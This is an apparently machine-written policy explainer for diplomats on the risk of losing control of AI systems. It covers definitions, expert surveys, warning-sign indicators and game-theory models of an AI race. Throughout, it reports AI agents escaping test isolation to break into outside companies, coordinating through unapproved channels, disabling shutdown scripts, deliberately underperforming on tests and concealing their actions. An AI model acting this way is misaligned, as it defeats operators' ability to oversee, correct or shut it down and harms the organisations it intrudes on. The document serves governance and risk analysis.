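# How diplomats can reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems

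## What loss of control means and why it concerns diplomats

Loss of control is a situation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern. It has become more pressing because companies now sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers and networks instead of only answering questions, and because some agents have already done things nobody asked them to do. In July 2026, for example, agents that the American company OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Governments, including those of the United States and China, have begun to discuss the problem with each other.

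The July break-in was a loss-of-control incident, meaning a single event in which an AI system acts without authorisation and its operator does not stop it in time, whether or not the operator regains control later. It was not loss of control in the full sense, because OpenAI could still shut its agents down. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Most of what diplomats can usefully discuss today concerns incidents and near misses, though the underlying fear is of a much larger loss of control.

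### Misuse, malfunction and escalation

Misuse means that a person directs an AI system to do harm and the system does it. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) describes a case in which hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, used the AI of the American company Anthropic in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers controlled the system throughout.

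In an ordinary malfunction, an AI system fails at its task, and people can correct it or switch it off once they notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, cites a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Such an answer could kill a patient, but the model is not resisting anyone. According to the report, loss of control would require far more capable systems that also used their abilities to undermine the people overseeing them.

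In military escalation, states make decisions that intensify their conflict. For example, two navies might patrol a strait with AI-guided drones. The drones do what their commanders want as each side orders them closer in response to the other and one commander finally orders a shot.

These categories overlap. A person might deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, which begins as misuse and ends as loss of control, and an accident with an AI system might set off an escalation. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. Police work and export controls address misuse, and product safety rules address malfunction. Neither helps a government much when a foreign company's AI agent has entered its networks without the company's knowledge.

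### What the published definitions include

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points out that "loss of control" has no generally agreed definition. Which events states would have to discuss depends on the definition they use.

Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and that getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes a stolen model run by a thief, which is still under someone's control, and any event the operator can end without serious harm or expense. The 2025 edition instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a test quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The newer wording adds cases where people know how to regain control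 but could do so only through a drastic step, such as shutting down a region's data centres. The 2026 report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, in which the system works against oversight. It leaves out the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee or reverse them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds and keeps the 2025 test.

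Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 definition and reads it as limited to catastrophic or existential risk. He separates the "extremely costly" cases, which need a response plan, from the "impossible" ones, which people can only prevent. He divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, where an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, where the problem arises from how people and systems work together. The accidental cases include societies that have grown too dependent on AI to turn it off, and groups of AI systems that interact faster than humans can supervise. His version therefore covers a wide range of causes, but only when the harm is severe. He does not discuss how anyone would detect or confirm an incident. He also leaves out geopolitics, which makes his account less useful to diplomats.

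Laws define loss of control differently, because a legal definition has to make clear when a company must report an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the wording of California's SB 53, which lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", where a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models. A single injury is enough to meet this definition, however easily control is regained, but a model that is out of control for a month and hurts nobody falls outside it. Another of the four covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, even if nobody is injured, provided this happens outside a test meant to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York adopted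 California's definition and dropped an earlier draft that had required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader than any of these. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and sets no threshold of severity, because its purpose is to make developers assess risks in advance.

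These texts classify the July break-in differently. It does not count as loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* or Gruetzemacher's stricter test. It also falls outside California's loss-of-control clause unless somebody was hurt, but it is clearly the kind of event developers are expected to foresee under the European code. Two governments that both say they take loss of control seriously could therefore disagree about whether such an event warrants a phone call.

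A scale might serve negotiators better than a single threshold. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale with three degrees, taken from work by Stix and others. In deviation, the harm is small and easy to interrupt. In bounded loss of control, the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it. In strict loss of control, the harm is severe and people can hardly interrupt it.

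### How people lose control of a system

Loss of control happens only when an AI system pursues a goal that nobody intended, it has the skill and access to act on that goal, and its operators notice too late or cannot stop it.

An AI system can develop unintended goals without malice or consciousness. Developers train a model by rewarding some results over others, but the reward often only approximates what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, without making them right more often. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Specialists call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts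 with what its developers or users intend.

A misaligned AI system that can only chat does limited damage. How much harm a system can do depends largely on whether it is connected to power grids, banks or cloud computing, whether it can reach the internet, and whether it may run programs or move money without asking a person first. Deployers make these choices, and governments can regulate them.

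Some losses of control have already been noticed late. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and those organisations reportedly had no idea, according to The Tribune's *TechTonic*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that the more serious form will also emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions, so there may be no dramatic moment to notice. Governments could also fail to stop a system even if it hasn't outwitted everyone. Gruetzemacher's containment measures go as far as cutting networks and electrical power, on which hospitals and supply chains also depend, and a government may hesitate to do this for longer than the situation allows.

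In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant abilities in AI systems, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Agents still lost track of long tasks and failed at them. Since the July incidents, some of the evidence has come from real companies' servers rather than the laboratory. However, according to The Pulse of NH's *What are the top threats posed by AI*, which carries an ABC News report, people had deliberately removed safeguards to test the models in all the incidents at issue. The incidents show that capable agents will take unauthorised routes to a goal, but they do not show whether such agents could hold out against operators determined to shut them down.

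### Why it is a matter between states

The effects of losing control of an AI system can cross borders. An agent that reaches the internet can act on machines in any country, and a system that copied itself might end up running in several. Gruetzemacher observes that an incident may begin in a single state, but dealing with a system entrenched around the world would require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty. This is a clear case for diplomacy, because a government that has to choose between asking a rival to switch off a data centre and disabling it without permission will want to have discussed the question beforehand.

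A victim may also mistake an accident for an attack. A break-in by a stray AI agent can look much like one by a foreign intelligence service, since in both cases the defender may see stolen credentials in use, files being read and traffic from abroad. Attribution is uncertain even in favourable conditions. Anthropic, whose own system the hackers had used against those 30 organisations, said only that a Chinese state-sponsored group was "very likely" responsible. If a defence ministry found an intrusion during a period of tension with the country it came from, and that country's government said an AI did it, the ministry would have no reason to believe this unless the two sides had some way of checking. This argument is based on how intrusions look to a defender, not on a recorded crisis, and negotiators should present it that way.

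Competition discourages companies and states from being cautious. Safeguards take time and money, while much of the harm from skipping them would fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting pressure on companies to trade risk reduction for faster releases. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry, including his own company, should slow down. The Tribune reports that President Trump answered such warnings by saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." A government that slows its own developers faces the drawbacks immediately, but much of the benefit depends on its rival slowing down too.

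Finally, private companies hold most of the knowledge about AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose models, know things about their systems that they rarely share, partly for commercial reasons. The public learned of the July break-ins largely through the companies' own disclosures. In most arms control, the negotiator's own government built the weapon and can describe it. But if a foreign counterpart asks whether an AI system behind an incident came from the diplomat's country, the diplomat may have to ask a company and then decide how far to trust the answer.

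### How far experts disagree

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The largest recent survey was conducted by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, the median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3% because some answers were very high, with about a quarter of respondents saying 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* looks at what appears to be the same survey, finds a lower quartile of 1%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

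People quote that 10% loosely. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI built with current methods as catastrophically dangerous, gives it as the chance that "this technology kills us all". The survey question also counted outcomes in which people survive but lose power, and it did not specify loss of control as the cause. The 1,580 respondents also don't represent the whole field. About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less.

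The same researchers put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, the date they gave was 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap, which is a good reason not to base a treaty timetable on either date.

Some people close to the technology expect trouble much sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Amodei has warned that a swarm of agents could be able to seize the internet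 within six to twelve months if companies do not put more time into safeguards.

Others think the scenario is speculative. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objects that predictions of extinction are not falsifiable, as scientific claims must be. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one often-cited route to catastrophe, an engineered virus, because making one takes far more than a design. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, calls the takeover risk overblown and considers centralised control of AI the bigger danger. His objection matters to diplomats because an agreement that left AI in the hands of a few governments and companies would bring about the centralisation he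 fears.

Polls with other questions do not narrow the range. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80%, some respondents called the risk low, and others declined to guess. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

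Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence instead of guessing. They reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the overall case "weakly plausible". Negotiators could easily misuse this rating as a probability, but it describes the quality and direction of the evidence. The main weakness they found was that test conditions were artificial, so no study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The review covers only systems up to mid-2025, which excludes the models in the July incidents.

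Khlaaf's objection is strong against forecasts of extinction but much weaker against the incidents, which investigators can examine and companies have admitted. A government can doubt those forecasts and still want someone to call when a foreign company's AI agent gets into its tax records.

### The diplomat's terms

In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, government representatives speak for their states. What they say can bind or embarrass their governments, so they tend to speak carefully.

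Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together experts and former officials. They cannot commit their governments, so they can try out ideas with little risk. When serving officials also attend in a private capacity, the dialogue is called Track 1.5.

A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a notification or a visit, that lowers the chance of misreading the other side without limiting what either side may do. For example, one government could tell another in advance that a company on its soil was about to run a large test of autonomous agents. A promise not to run the test would not be a confidence-building measure, because it would limit what that side may do.

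## Agreeing on the risk before bargaining over it

Before governments can bargain over loss of control, they need roughly the same idea of what it is and how close it might be. In nuclear arms control, each side could count at least some of the other's missiles. No full loss of control has happened yet, so there is nothing comparable to count, and two delegations could talk for days before noticing that they were worried about different things.

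They can reduce this problem by commissioning a joint review of the evidence, agreeing on categories of risk, choosing warning signs, rehearsing scenarios, and then deciding when to revise the assessment. None of these steps limits what a state may do, so governments can take them while they disagree about nearly everything else.

### Who reviews the evidence

Two international reviews already exist. One is the International AI Safety Report, requested by the states that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit. Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers, recalls that governments had many questions about AI and little agreement on the technical facts (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 100 experts contributed. The UN, the EU, the OECD and 29 nations each nominated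 a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations.

The UN General Assembly set up the other review, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that the panel has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel describes its mandate as scientific and non-political, documenting what scientists agree and disagree on and leaving policy to governments. Members approve a text by "broad consensus", without having to endorse every point.

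The United States supported the first Safety Report but declined to back the 2026 edition. In February 2026 it and Paraguay voted against appointing the UN Panel's members, while 117 states voted in favour. American diplomats objected that the UN was overreaching. Two Americans still sit on the Panel, along with two Chinese members and a Russian, because members serve in a personal capacity. An American negotiator may therefore know the findings well but be unable to cite the document that contains them.

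The Panel wrote in July 2026 that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control are lacking, and that evidence of agents violating their instructions is accumulating. In September it published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief takes loss of control to mean that people have no reliable way to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. This is close to the European code's wording. Unlike the Safety Report's definition, it doesn't depend on how hard it would be to regain control.

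The Panel draws two lessons from the break-in. One is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. These problems need different remedies. Better isolation and stricter handling of passwords would help with poor security. But Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage of the brief saying that a more capable system can be worse if its goal is wrong, because it pursues that goal more effectively. A delegation that accepts "the Panel's findings" may have only the cybersecurity lesson in mind, so it is worth asking whether it accepts both.

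### Speed, government control and mild wording

The obvious model for such reviews is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Its scientists write long reports, and delegates from the member governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, but they can't stop governments from deleting an awkward passage. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed several charts that grouped countries' emissions by income.

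The IPCC is also slow. Its last two synthesis reports came out in 2014 and 2023. The UN's AI Panel produced a preliminary report within a year of the resolution that created it, and took about two months to assess the July break-in. It was this fast partly because no government has to approve its text. Even a yearly report may be too slow for AI, since the Safety Report's February 2026 edition came out five months before the break-in.

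The drawback of this speed is that any government can dismiss the AI reports as the opinions of some scientists, whereas a government that has approved an IPCC summary cannot easily disown it later. Negotiators might get some of the speed and some of the commitment by leaving the long report to the scientists and asking governments to adopt a single page of its findings.

Critics of shared assessments object that a text everyone can accept will be the least alarming one on offer. The charts deleted in Berlin support their objection. Independence from governments may not prevent the problem. In 2013 the historian Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues argued that climate scientists themselves tended to err "on the side of least drama". A recent AI report could be read the same way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) was published four months after the break-in by the World Internet Conference,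 a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and several Western institutions. It treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and puts loss of control among risks whose triggers remain "insufficiently understood" and which call for "forward-looking assessment".

The UN Panel is the best evidence that wording doesn't have to be mild when governments don't edit the text. Its members come from 37 countries, including rivals, and they still concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", according to the Panel's release. When governments do edit the text, a mild sentence that a rival has accepted can be more useful in a negotiation than a strong one it rejects, because the rival can no longer claim that the problem is imaginary. The objection is still a good reason not to treat a negotiated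 summary as the best estimate of the danger. Governments should read the scientists' full report for that.

A sceptical government could also complain of the opposite bias. Bengio, who has warned publicly about these risks for years, leads one review and co-chairs the other, so the reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Sorting the risks

The Safety Report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places loss of control among the malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests using these categories to frame talks between China and the United States. Xiao is deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University in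 Beijing, which suggests that at least some Chinese experts would accept a vocabulary that came out of a British summit. Xiao narrows the first category to misuse by *non-state* actors, however, and both governments may find it convenient that this leaves out anything a government does with AI.

China classifies the risks differently. TC260, a standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator), publishes a national framework on AI safety. The 2026 version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, separates risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application, and "derivative" risks to society. Loss of control appears under all three. A model that deceives its testers is an inherent risk, an agent that starts a cyberattack on its own is an application risk, and AI escaping human control altogether is a derivative risk.

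These classifications affect who deals with the problem. Officials who see loss of control as a malfunction will probably want tests and fault reports. Those who see it as an existential risk may leave it to a research programme and return to it in ten years. Negotiators can avoid choosing one list by making a table of how each side would classify half a dozen events and keeping it as an annex. The July break-in would be a good first entry.

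### What officials mean by control

Chinese official language on loss of control has become more concrete with each edition of TC260's framework. The first edition, in September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Framework 2.0, a year later, added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede these developments, and introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body and treats Framework 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks.

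TC260's Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, includes behaviour that models have already shown. It cites industry reports that some models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and that others deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. This last example matches the July break-in, although the passage doesn't name OpenAI.

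The framework is guidance, not law, but regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise companies, as a Chinese law professor explains in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, has higher standing and lists AI security among the risks that authorities must prepare for. It mentions AI security only briefly and doesn't set out what officials should do if an AI system escapes control. It still helps foreign negotiators, because it gives Chinese officials a domestic reason to discuss AI emergencies. President Xi Jinping gave them another in July 2026, when he called for early warning and emergency response systems and said that AI should "always remain under human control".

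Western governments have no single position. In September, 22 countries adopted a declaration led by Finland and Norway that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The wording is very close to Xi's. The same month, President Trump dismissed fears that AI might endanger humans as a "hoax", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لجنة علمية عالمية تؤكد أخطار الذكاء الاصطناعي*, citing Bloomberg. Yet in June his administration had issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao reads as treating AI safety as part of national security.

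The two sides agree most clearly on specific behaviour. Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called on 1 September for particular vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The UN Panel, whose members include Americans and Europeans, shares this concern. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety group Concordia AI, says in the same article that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

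The shared vocabulary hides at least three differences:

- **Who is in control.** The 22 countries pointed towards an independent supervisory body. China relies on state standards, security assessments and duties on developers, and it hasn't proposed independent monitors inside companies. "Human control" could mean either arrangement.
- **How serious the event is.** The Chinese word *shikong*, "out of control", covers a single robot that disrupts a warehouse as well as a threat to human survival. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so an offer to discuss AI *anquan* might concern runaway agents, or hackers, or both.
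- **Where the danger comes from.** TC260 lists other countries' export controls among the inherent risks of AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. China's state security minister has also described advanced American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure.

The Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, published in OhmyNews, argues that Washington fears technology escaping human control, while Beijing fears it escaping the order of state and society. This overstates the difference, since TC260 also worries about models that ignore shutdown commands, and Washington worries about more than runaway AI. But the export-control clause shows why the difference matters. If the two governments agreed to "cooperate on AI safety risks", Chinese diplomats could raise chip restrictions under that heading in good faith, and the Americans would think they were changing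 the subject. A text that refers to "an AI system that keeps running after its operator has ordered it to stop" would leave much less room for this misunderstanding.

### Choosing warning signs

According to Bengio in the Panel's release, people could lose control of an AI system that has the wrong goal, enough skill to act on it and surroundings that don't stop it. Negotiators can look for at least one sign of each condition. They also need to know whether governments would hear about an incident. A foreign ministry could follow the five signs below without access to secret data.

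| Warning sign | Measure | Value in 2026 | Source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work alone for longer | Length of software task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time | At least 16 hours for the leading model tested in spring; doubling every four to seven months | METR, a research group that tests AI agents; Scientific Panel | METR considers estimates above 16 hours highly uncertain, and the tasks are mostly software |
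| Models recognise and mislead tests | Share of tests in which a model notices the test or hides what it did | Growing, with no common rate | Scientific Panel | A model that hides its behaviour well lowers the figure |
| Agents coordinate without permission | Messages and files sent through channels that nobody approved | More than 70,000 among about 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident | dpa-AFX, from the Panel's brief | One incident, with nothing to compare it to |
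| Agents enter outside systems | Organisations that developers admit their agents entered without authorisation | At least four: Hugging Face and three disclosed by Anthropic | The companies' own disclosures | Companies may not notice or may not tell |
| Governments cannot hear of incidents | Share of 24 countries with fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses | Under 30%, at the end of August | World Internet Conference | Based on public documents, which may describe arrangements that don't work |

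Some of these numbers can be read in more than one way. If the count of admitted break-ins rises from four to ten, agents may be getting out more often, or companies may have become more honest, which would be good news. If tests detect less deception, models may have stopped deceiving people, or they may have got better at it. Negotiators should therefore write down in advance what each side would conclude from a rise or a fall, so that neither reads the new figure as proof of what it already thought.

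It also helps to choose signs that don't single out one country. Most of the break-ins on the list involve American companies, and an American delegation might resent a list that counted only those. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August. A count of escapes from test environments would therefore include developers in both countries.

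### Rehearsing a crisis and revising the assessment

A tabletop exercise puts officials in an invented crisis and makes them decide what to do. There is little sign that governments run these exercises together for AI. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 countries and found that cross-border exercises and exchanges of risk information were among the most evident gaps.

The closest thing to a record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies racing to build ever more powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between the players were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course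 of a game. The players had nothing real to lose, and loss of control is only one of the dangers in the game, so the facilitators' observations suggest what to rehearse more than what would happen.

Two governments could rehearse something closer to the events of July. In separate rooms, each team learns that an intruder has entered its country's tax records and that the traffic leads back to the other country. An hour later, the other government says that a company's AI agent got loose during a test. The organisers then ask each team what evidence it would need to believe this, and whether it could supply the same evidence if the roles were reversed. Both governments would come away with a list of the information they are missing, without the pressure of a real incident. The exercise would be worthwhile if, for example, both teams asked for the agent's activity logs and discovered that their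 own law gives them no power to obtain these from a company.

The last step is to fix when the assessment expires. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, with shorter briefs in between, and TC260 has issued a new edition of its framework every September for three years. Either could serve as an annual date for revision. A date alone would have failed in 2026, though, because it would have left negotiators working in August with an account written before the July break-in. The parties can add a trigger, such as a confirmed entry into an outside system, that brings their experts together within a few weeks. (Which incidents one government must report to another is a separate and harder question.)

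A trigger also gives a party that dislikes the agreed categories a chance to reopen them whenever something goes wrong. The parties can prevent this by limiting unscheduled revisions to the evidence and the warning signs, and revising the categories only in the yearly review.

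## Working out what rival states can accept

Two governments can agree on how dangerous losing control of AI would be and still both take the risk. Each may fear that if it slows down alone, its rival will gain a lasting advantage and the world will be hardly any safer. A negotiator therefore has to find out what a rival would do if it expected others to hold back, and what would convince it that the others will.

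### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two states compete for a prize worth 100, which stands for the wealth and military power that leading in AI might bring. Each state either restrains itself or races, which means developing AI as fast as it can with fewer precautions. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10.

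There may also be a catastrophe that costs each state an amount L, in the same units as the prize. The chance of this is 5% if both restrain themselves, 20% if one races and 25% if both do. On average, a state can expect the following:

| | The other state restrains itself | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains itself** | 50 − 0.05L | 10 − 0.20L |
| **This state races** | 90 − 0.20L | 50 − 0.25L |

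If the other state restrains itself, racing brings an extra 40 but adds 15 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 0.15L. Racing is therefore the better choice if L is below about 267. If the other state races, racing still brings an extra 40 but adds only 5 points of risk, because the danger is already high, so racing is the better choice if L is below 800.

- **Below 267**, racing is better for each state whatever the other does. Both race, although both would prefer joint restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
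- **Between 267 and 800**, each state does best by doing what the other does. Joint restraint can last, but so can a race, and the outcome depends on what each expects. This is a coordination game.
- **Above 800**, each state restrains itself regardless.

Suppose state A believes L is 200 and state B believes it is 500. A races, because 200 is below 267. B would show restraint if A did, but it can see that A won't. B then expects −90 from restraint and −75 from racing, so it races too. By their own estimates, A gets 0 and B gets −75, when mutual restraint would have given them 40 and 25.

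Shared evidence could change this, but only if it raises A's estimate. An increase from 200 to 300 would make joint restraint possible. If A's estimate stayed at 200, raising B's from 500 to 700 would achieve nothing.

A would still need reassurance that its rival will show restraint, and the less a government fears catastrophe, the more reassurance it will want. With L at 300, restraint is the better choice only for a state that is at least 83% sure the other will restrain itself too. That threshold falls to 30% when L is 500, and to 7% when L is 700.

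Verification can work even if neither state changes its mind about the danger. Suppose inspectors would catch a state that races alone early enough to cut its share from 90 to 70, leaving 30 for the other. With the original beliefs of 200 and 500, B now does best by restraining itself whatever A does, and A's best response is to restrain itself too.

The example has only two states and treats each as a single player, but the games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* also produced races between companies, with or without state backing. The states in the example also choose only once, and they can't respond later or make progress in secret.

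### What the published models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, presents the closest published model. It assumes that exactly one of two equally capable countries with the same beliefs will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all important tasks. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm. Joint restraint becomes stable once this harm exceeds (0.5 − x) times the gap in value between the first and second prizes, where x is the slower country's chance of still coming first. If x is 20%, the harm has to exceed 30% of the gap.

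Other calculations suggest that a modest risk of doom could be enough to sustain an agreement. According to the 2026 forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 10% chance of doom makes a joint pause stable if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also starts from a 10% chance of doom and assumes that victory is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperation. Breaking an agreement would then make sense only if a state thought the odds of winning were at least 3 to 1 in its favor. Nobody can measure these ratios, and a leader who thinks that second place means subjugation will choose very different ones.

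In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would bring a decisive military advantage. They still conclude that states that put survival first should cooperate, because racing to build it would increase the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and both sides suffer equally from a catastrophe. A state bears this harm whether it waits or deploys, so the harm cancels out of its decision. A bigger catastrophe therefore deters no one and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it.

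The worked example shows where this disagreement comes from. A state facing a racing rival restrains itself when L is above 800 only because a second racer raises the risk from 20% to 25%. If the risk were 25% either way, the state would gain an extra 40 by racing at no extra risk, so it would race whatever the value of L. Much therefore depends on how much more dangerous it is for two states to race instead of one, which delegations could ask their scientists. Tan's result is also a reason to negotiate early, while a rival's restraint is still believable.

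*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed over time, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes more likely the further AI capabilities get ahead of it. The companies race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either behavior can last. If secrecy delays each company's view of its rival's progress, restraint in this middle range lasts only when the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead.

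Repeated contact helps less than diplomats might hope. In ordinary repeated games, players cooperate because they expect to be punished in later rounds if they cheat. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would end the game, leaving no later rounds. In their repeated game, cooperation is easiest to sustain when a breakthrough is unlikely in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other, and finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

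### Whether anyone gains when a rival loses control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a state that races. It may lose the race, it may provoke a war, and humanity may lose control of the resulting AI.

War could break out because AI capabilities are hard to measure and both sides may expect to win. A state might also attack before its rival pulls too far ahead. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. If they are right, the worked example overstates the lone racer's expected payoff, because the racer may be attacked before receiving its 90.

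They also claim that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence. If so, all states would have a reason to share solutions. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The claim rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

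The harm from losing control of a superintelligence would very plausibly cross borders, but this is less certain for smaller incidents. For example, an AI agent that wipes its own government's tax records may do no damage abroad.

**Other states might profit from a loss of control, at least for a while.** An accident could halt a rival's AI programme or drive its customers elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Lukas Gloor that an escaping AI might offer its source code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", an offer that a desperate government could accept.

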